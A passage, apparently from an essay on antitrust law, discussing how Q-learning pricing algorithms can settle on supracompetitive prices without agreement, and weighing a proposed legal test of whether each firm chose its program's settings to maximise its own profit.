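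Those cases leave open what a court should do when firms charge supracompetitive prices without an agreement. *Learning to Charge More* proves that Q-learning firms in its model have a positive probability of reaching such prices and staying there forever, even though they start with uninformative tables, share no data and receive no instruction to collude.

Carissimo and colleagues want the law to require a firm to show that it chose its program's settings to maximise its own profit, given what its rivals were doing. This test would catch designers who coordinated in secret, but it would be harder to apply to firms that independently bought the same product. It would also clear the pairs that charged high prices in Luo and colleagues' experiment, because each firm had chosen the program that was best for itself.
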